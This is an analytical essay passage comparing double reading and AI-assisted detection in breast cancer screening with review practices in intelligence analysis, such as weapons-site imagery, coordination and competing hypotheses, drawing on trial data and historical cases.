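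Annett and colleagues discuss the same danger for biological weapons in an essay that the National Defense University published in December 2025. They point out that AI that can find anomalies can also help remove or obscure them. They worry most about public health data, because a state could falsify it to hide where an outbreak began or to create alarm about an outbreak that never happened. Somebody could also fabricate evidence to accuse an innocent country of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

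The essay gives no examples of the possibilities it describes, but Curveball shows that the last one is realistic. Agencies usually expect deception to come from the suspected state. If a third party can plant signs of a weapons program, an innocent country may look guilty, and its denials will sound like those of a guilty one. Annett and colleagues expect some governments to resist AI verification because they distrust the algorithms or fear espionage. A government that anticipates false accusations also has a reasonable motive for resisting, so analysts shouldn't treat refusal as strong evidence of a program.

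One of the essay's remedies is software that explains its results. This might help governments trust one another's findings, but in Sandia's study of document reviewers, explanations seemed to make wrong suggestions more convincing. A better proposal is to hold exercises in which one team tries to deceive the system and another tries to detect the deception. Unlike ordinary test images, such exercises would measure sensitivity against an opponent who adapts, though only for the tricks that the first team thought of.

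### Whether people and machines fall for the same tricks

Deception is less dangerous when it fools the software or the analyst but not both, as is sometimes the case. A change to an image that is too small for a person to see may mislead software without affecting an analyst's judgment. Software that only compares pictures can't be misled by a story about contaminated meat. But a language model that summarizes official statements could be misled by the story, or could pass it on to an analyst who believes it.

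Other kinds of deception defeat both people and software. If a weapons plant looks like any other factory from above, neither can recognize it from the picture. Software can also inherit people's mistakes through its training data. Before 1991, analysts would not have labeled Al Hakam a biological weapons site, so software trained on their labels would have learned to classify similar sites as harmless.

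People and software may have different weaknesses, but the difference helps only if people look at the image. An analyst who relies on the absence of a software flag, as Kunar and colleagues' participants seemed to, will miss a site that an attack has hidden from the software, even if it would be obvious to anyone who looked.

Researchers can test how far the weaknesses of people and software overlap, and medical studies offer designs to copy. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested both software and human readers on images altered to mislead the software. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compares how well people and machines cope with blurred images. Ten radiologists read the same 720 breast examinations, each blurred to a different degree for each reader. Sandia or a satellite agency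 could run similar tests with pictures of buildings. Blurring only approximates deception, however, because an opponent would choose the changes that do the most harm.

The most useful check on an image may be information of another kind. After the 1991 war, the US government gave United Nations inspectors in Iraq satellite and spy-plane images. American photo interpreters at first objected when the inspectors' findings contradicted their analysis. Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspectors, arranged for the two groups to go through the images together. The inspectors knew biology and had been inside the buildings. They explained what the interpreters were getting wrong, and the interpretations improved.

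## Second readers and their substitutes

The inspectors in Iraq could correct the photo interpreters because the inspectors had been inside the buildings. But in breast screening, the second reader looks at the same images as the first and has similar training, so a second reading helps only if the two readers make different mistakes.

### Two readers and a rule for disagreement

In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (very suspicious). If both give only 1s, the woman gets her next invitation two years later. If either gives a higher score, the two discuss the case, a step called consensus, and decide whether to recall her for tests. They bring in a third colleague if they can't agree. Some programs instead use arbitration, in which a third radiologist decides whenever the first two disagree.

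Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screening examination. Screening found 3,024 cancers. In 697 of these (23%), one of the two readers had scored the examination as normal. With only one reader, the program would presumably have missed about half of the 697.

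A second reader also raises more false alarms, which the discussion is meant to remove. The Norwegian readers disagreed about 7.4% of examinations and dismissed three quarters of those after discussion. Of the women they recalled after a disagreement, 8% had cancer, compared with 21% of recalled women whom both readers had found suspicious.

Radiologists also make mistakes in the discussion. Of the 27,008 women they dismissed after a disagreement, 340 were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest examining such women again after one year instead of two. An intelligence agency could similarly order new images sooner for any site that one analyst suspected but colleagues dismissed, which would cost little.

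von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, compared each reader's own decisions with the joint ones for 54,808 Danish women.

| | Cancers found | False alarms per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 65.6% | 28.5 |
| Second reader | 61.6% | 23.6 |
| After consensus | 72.0% | 23.5 |

Together the readers found more cancers with no more false alarms, so they had not simply adopted a more lenient criterion. The benefit may be a little smaller than the table shows, because each radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same images and may have been less careful as a result.

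### Mistakes in common

Suppose that each of two readers misses 20% of targets. If their errors are independent, the second reader also misses 20% of the targets that the first one missed, so both miss only 4%. If their errors are correlated, the share is larger:

Share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reader misses a share m of cases and the correlation between their errors is r, both readers miss a share m² + r × m(1 − m). The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each reader misses 20% of cases and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. With independent errors, both would miss only 4%, so the second reader removes half as many misses as it would if the errors were independent.

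Radiologists often miss the same cancers. If the Danish readers had made independent errors, at least one of them would have flagged about 87% of the cancers, but their joint decisions caught 72%. (Part of this gap comes from cancers that one reader flagged but that were dismissed in discussion.) In Norway, both readers gave a normal score to 735 of the 3,935 cancers diagnosed through screening or in the two years after it. That is 19%, whereas independent errors would have produced about 8% or 9%, which implies a correlation between the readers' errors of close to 0.5.

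That figure overstates how alike radiologists are, because many of the 735 cancers were not visible on the images. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight. If the same share of the 735 were visible, the correlation for visible cancers is only about 0.1 to 0.2. A second radiologist is therefore good at catching visible cancers that a colleague overlooked, but can't detect cancers that the image doesn't show.

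Software can make readers' mistakes more alike even if the readers never speak to each other. Suppose software marks 80% of targets, and each reader misses 6% of the marked targets and 77% of the unmarked ones. Each reader still misses about 20% of all targets, but both miss about 12%, because most of their misses are among the same unmarked targets. These numbers are invented, but participants in Sandia's letter experiments also missed many of the targets that had no box.

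An agency can avoid this by hiding the software's output from one or both readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Examinations with a high enough AI score went to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this arrangement worked better than two readers alone.

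### American radiologists and their software

Double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries by 2008, but few American clinics had adopted it. Most American radiologists came to use CAD instead of a second reader. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, began to pay more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

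Fenton and colleagues studied 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time. According to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, radiologists with CAD recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had a biopsy. Early detection did not clearly improve. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at the seven facilities fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. For every cancer that the software marked, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks.

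*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists had read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Supporters of CAD could blame the earlier results on clinics that still used film or on radiologists who were new to CAD, but all of these mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

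Of the radiologists in the study, 107 had read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to either method. But they also cite earlier research in which radiologists, like Kunar's amateurs, were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if CAD had not marked it.

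A randomized trial in England had a more favorable result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. Most of the 31,057 women had their images read both ways. Among these women, the two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

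If two readers are better than one, and one reader with CAD matches two, then CAD must have helped in England. This may be because English readers were better at ignoring false marks. Their specificity with CAD was 96.9%, compared with 91.6% in Lehman's American data. They were also taking part in a trial, which may have made them more careful. I expect an agency that just buys software and distributes it to get results closer to the American ones.

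### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial, second readers still read some images, but far fewer. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to show them. Radiologists were instructed to do this at the end of the reading.

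The table combines these results with the final ones from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

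Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised about as many false alarms (772 against 765). This is strong evidence that a breast screening program doesn't need two people to read every image. Many Swedish regions have started using AI this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The result is therefore weaker than ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) suggests when it reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse for interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer large tumors (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive types (43 against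 59) among interval cancers in the AI group, but only as descriptive findings.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the additional cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers in each group, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Later screening rounds should show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

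The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the software's contribution from the workflow's. Hernström and colleagues tentatively credit both. They deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is fairly likely. Hernström and colleagues were thus trying to benefit from the low-prevalence effect. To measure how much this helped, they would have needed a third group with the same software but hidden scores.

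*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarizes a Korean study in which single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. That workflow resembles American CAD, so better software probably explains much of the improvement over CAD. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by only 4%. However, the studies used different software in different countries, and the review advises against using its own pooled estimate.

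The radiologists in the Swedish trial used their own judgment as well as the software's scores. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

Weapons analysts could copy this workflow for satellite images. But if a state learned how to get a low score for its weapons site, the software would not mark the site, the first analyst would be told to expect nothing, and no second analyst would check the image.

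### Planted cases instead of a second reader

If the second reader mainly catches targets that the first one missed because they were rare, a program might do as well by making targets less rare instead. Chen and Howe (2016) tested this idea in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They thought it promising partly because two searchers in earlier experiments by Wolfe's group had tended to miss the same rare targets.

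In one condition, two people searched each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target. These planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers knew about the planted cases and got feedback on them. Reviewers checked what the searchers reported in the real cases.

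The first experiment used letters on a noisy background, and the second used fuzzy disks that looked a little like tumors. In both, people with planted cases probably found more of the real targets. But in the second experiment, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and searchers got no better at telling targets from harmless disks. Chen and Howe call this ability "sensitivity", as psychologists often do, so they report no gain in sensitivity although the share of targets found probably rose. They recommend against trying the method in clinics.

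The study was small, with seven pairs of searchers, mostly students, in each experiment. The comparison was also slightly uneven. In the condition with planted cases, a report counted if either of two reviewers agreed with it, which may have let more false alarms through. Still, the result fits the other evidence that frequent targets make people more willing to say "yes" without making them better at judging. An agency could use planted cases in a first search of images, where a false alarm leads to a second look, but it should not expect them to help analysts decide what a building is for.

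### What intelligence agencies do

Before publication, supervisors review drafts of intelligence reports, and analysts in other offices and agencies comment on them, a process known as coordination. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, describes this process. He thought that review by a varied team generally made reports much sounder, but he had also seen it suppress good judgments.

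In 1989, some months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that German reunification was becoming possible. Colleagues each asked for small changes to correct overstatements and misreadings. A senior reviewer then cut most of what remained of the argument from the paper's main conclusions. Jack Davis also admits that he once delayed a junior analyst's paper because it contradicted his own view of a country. Events soon proved the junior analyst right.

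Reviewers sometimes defer too much instead. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the official in charge of warnings for the US intelligence agencies was ready to raise the alarm two weeks in a row. Each time, he first consulted the CIA's Middle East experts and accepted their view that war was unlikely. If he had been a second reader in Norway, he would have recorded his suspicion before hearing their view, and the disagreement would have triggered a discussion.

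Adding more people doesn't solve the problem if they share an assumption. At least a thousand intelligence professionals contributed in some way to the 1962 judgment that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Before the Iraq war, a CIA weapons analyst assumed that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons and examined the evidence for one particular weapon on that basis. These are anecdotes about famous failures, as Jack Davis acknowledges, and we can't infer from them how often review prevents a mistake.

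Agencies also have procedures meant to encourage disagreement. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, usually after the responsible analysts have agreed on it. Jack Davis recommends this for questions where a mistake would be especially serious, though he notes that analysts usually keep their original judgment. An agency can also give the same evidence to a competing team. The CIA did this in 1976, when outside experts known as Team B reassessed Soviet military power and came to much more alarming conclusions. Organizers had chosen members who were already pessimistic about Soviet intentions, and some of the team's claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. The members of such a team may all make the same mistakes, although these differ from the mistakes of the agency's own analysts.

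The best-known structured technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst should favor the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. For Iraq's aluminum tubes, the table would have needed a column for the possibility that they were meant for rockets.

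The table below compares these practices with three features of double reading. The entries describe typical use, and agencies could organize any of the practices differently.

| Practice | Second person starts from the original evidence | Judges before hearing the first opinion | Covers cases that nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisory review | Seldom | No | No |
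| Coordination | Sometimes | No | No |
| Competing team | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Devil's advocate | Yes | No | No |
| Competing hypotheses | Often no second person | No | No |

None of the substitutes covers cases that nobody flagged, because reviewers work from written reports, and analysts seldom write them about buildings they found uninteresting. Most of the substitutes also lack a rule that gives a lone dissenter's view any force. For example, the Energy Department was right about the aluminum tubes but was outvoted.

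### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Heuer's technique has done poorly in experiments with real analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who used no particular method. Both groups estimated probabilities in an invented case for which the researchers could calculate the right answers. Those who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

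In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may even have made judgments less consistent.

The technique could still help in weapons analysis, because the researchers in these experiments supplied the hypotheses, and its main value may be to make an analyst think of rockets in the first place. But agencies have little reason to rely on it as their chief protection against error. Analysts also often skip it when time is short, according to *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* (Shea, 2021), a paper from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

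A simpler method worked much better in the 2018 experiment. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. Averaging, like double reading, helps because separate people make partly different mistakes. It would help less if the analysts had talked first and settled on a common view.

Shea worries most that software makes analysts more one-sided. An analyst who suspects that a country is using a certain chemical in a new weapon will search for documents about that chemical and that weapon, and the search engine will return more documents like those. Shea proposes tools that also look for evidence against the analyst's hypothesis. Language models have made this much easier since 2021. An analyst can now ask one for other explanations of a purchase and get a list in seconds. But two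 analysts who ask the same model may get the same list and so miss the same explanation.

### What blind second readings would cost

An agency could adopt double reading directly for satellite images. In the earlier example, software searched 100,000 facilities and flagged 1,508, including eight of the ten weapons sites. Suppose an analyst then looks at every image for ten seconds and misses 20% of the flagged weapons sites and 60% of the unflagged ones. The next table shows what a second analyst with the same miss rates would add.

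| Second reading of | Time | Additional weapons sites found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,508 flagged facilities | 4 hours | 1.3 |
| 98,492 unflagged facilities | 274 hours | 0.5 |

These miss rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two analysts' errors are independent within each group. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the last column. Reading the flagged images twice is obviously worthwhile. Reading the others twice would take one analyst about seven weeks and would probably find nothing, but many governments would think a one in two chance of finding a secret weapons site was worth the time.

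Settling disagreements could take more time than the reading. If analysts disagreed as often as Norwegian radiologists do, they would have about 7,400 cases to discuss. At five minutes each, the discussions would last more than 600 hours and take up more than 1,200 hours of analysts' time, since each involves two analysts. An agency might therefore order another image for most disagreements and discuss only those that remain.

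A cheaper option is to read a random sample of unflagged images twice. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no weapons site, but it would contain many new buildings, fences and vents. By comparing two analysts' lists of these objects, the agency could estimate how many both had overlooked:

Missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

This formula assumes independent errors, so its estimate is usually too low. Applied to the cancers that Norwegian screening found, it predicts that both readers missed about 52. But both readers gave normal scores to 735 women who had an interval cancer, and perhaps 150 to 180 of those cancers were visible. The agency should treat the estimate as a minimum.

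Written assessments are a harder case. If each file takes a day, a second reading of all 1,508 flagged facilities would take one analyst about seven years. An agency could reserve second readings for files that might lead to an inspection or an accusation. It would also have to let the second analyst gather evidence rather than just read the first analyst's file.

It is also hard to keep the second analyst from guessing the first one's opinion. An analyst who receives a single file on a warehouse will assume that somebody finds the warehouse suspicious. The agency could mix in files on facilities that nobody suspects, as Evans and colleagues mixed planted mammograms into a clinic's normal work, but every added file takes another day.

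Secrecy makes it harder to get an independent second reading. Agencies restrict who may see certain sources, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise to judge a centrifuge part, and they have often worked together for years and share the same assumptions.

Restricted access could sometimes be useful, however. If the second analyst is not allowed to see a particular informant's reports, the agency can find out how much of the case depends on them. An analyst who had assessed Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories without Curveball's reports would have had almost no evidence.
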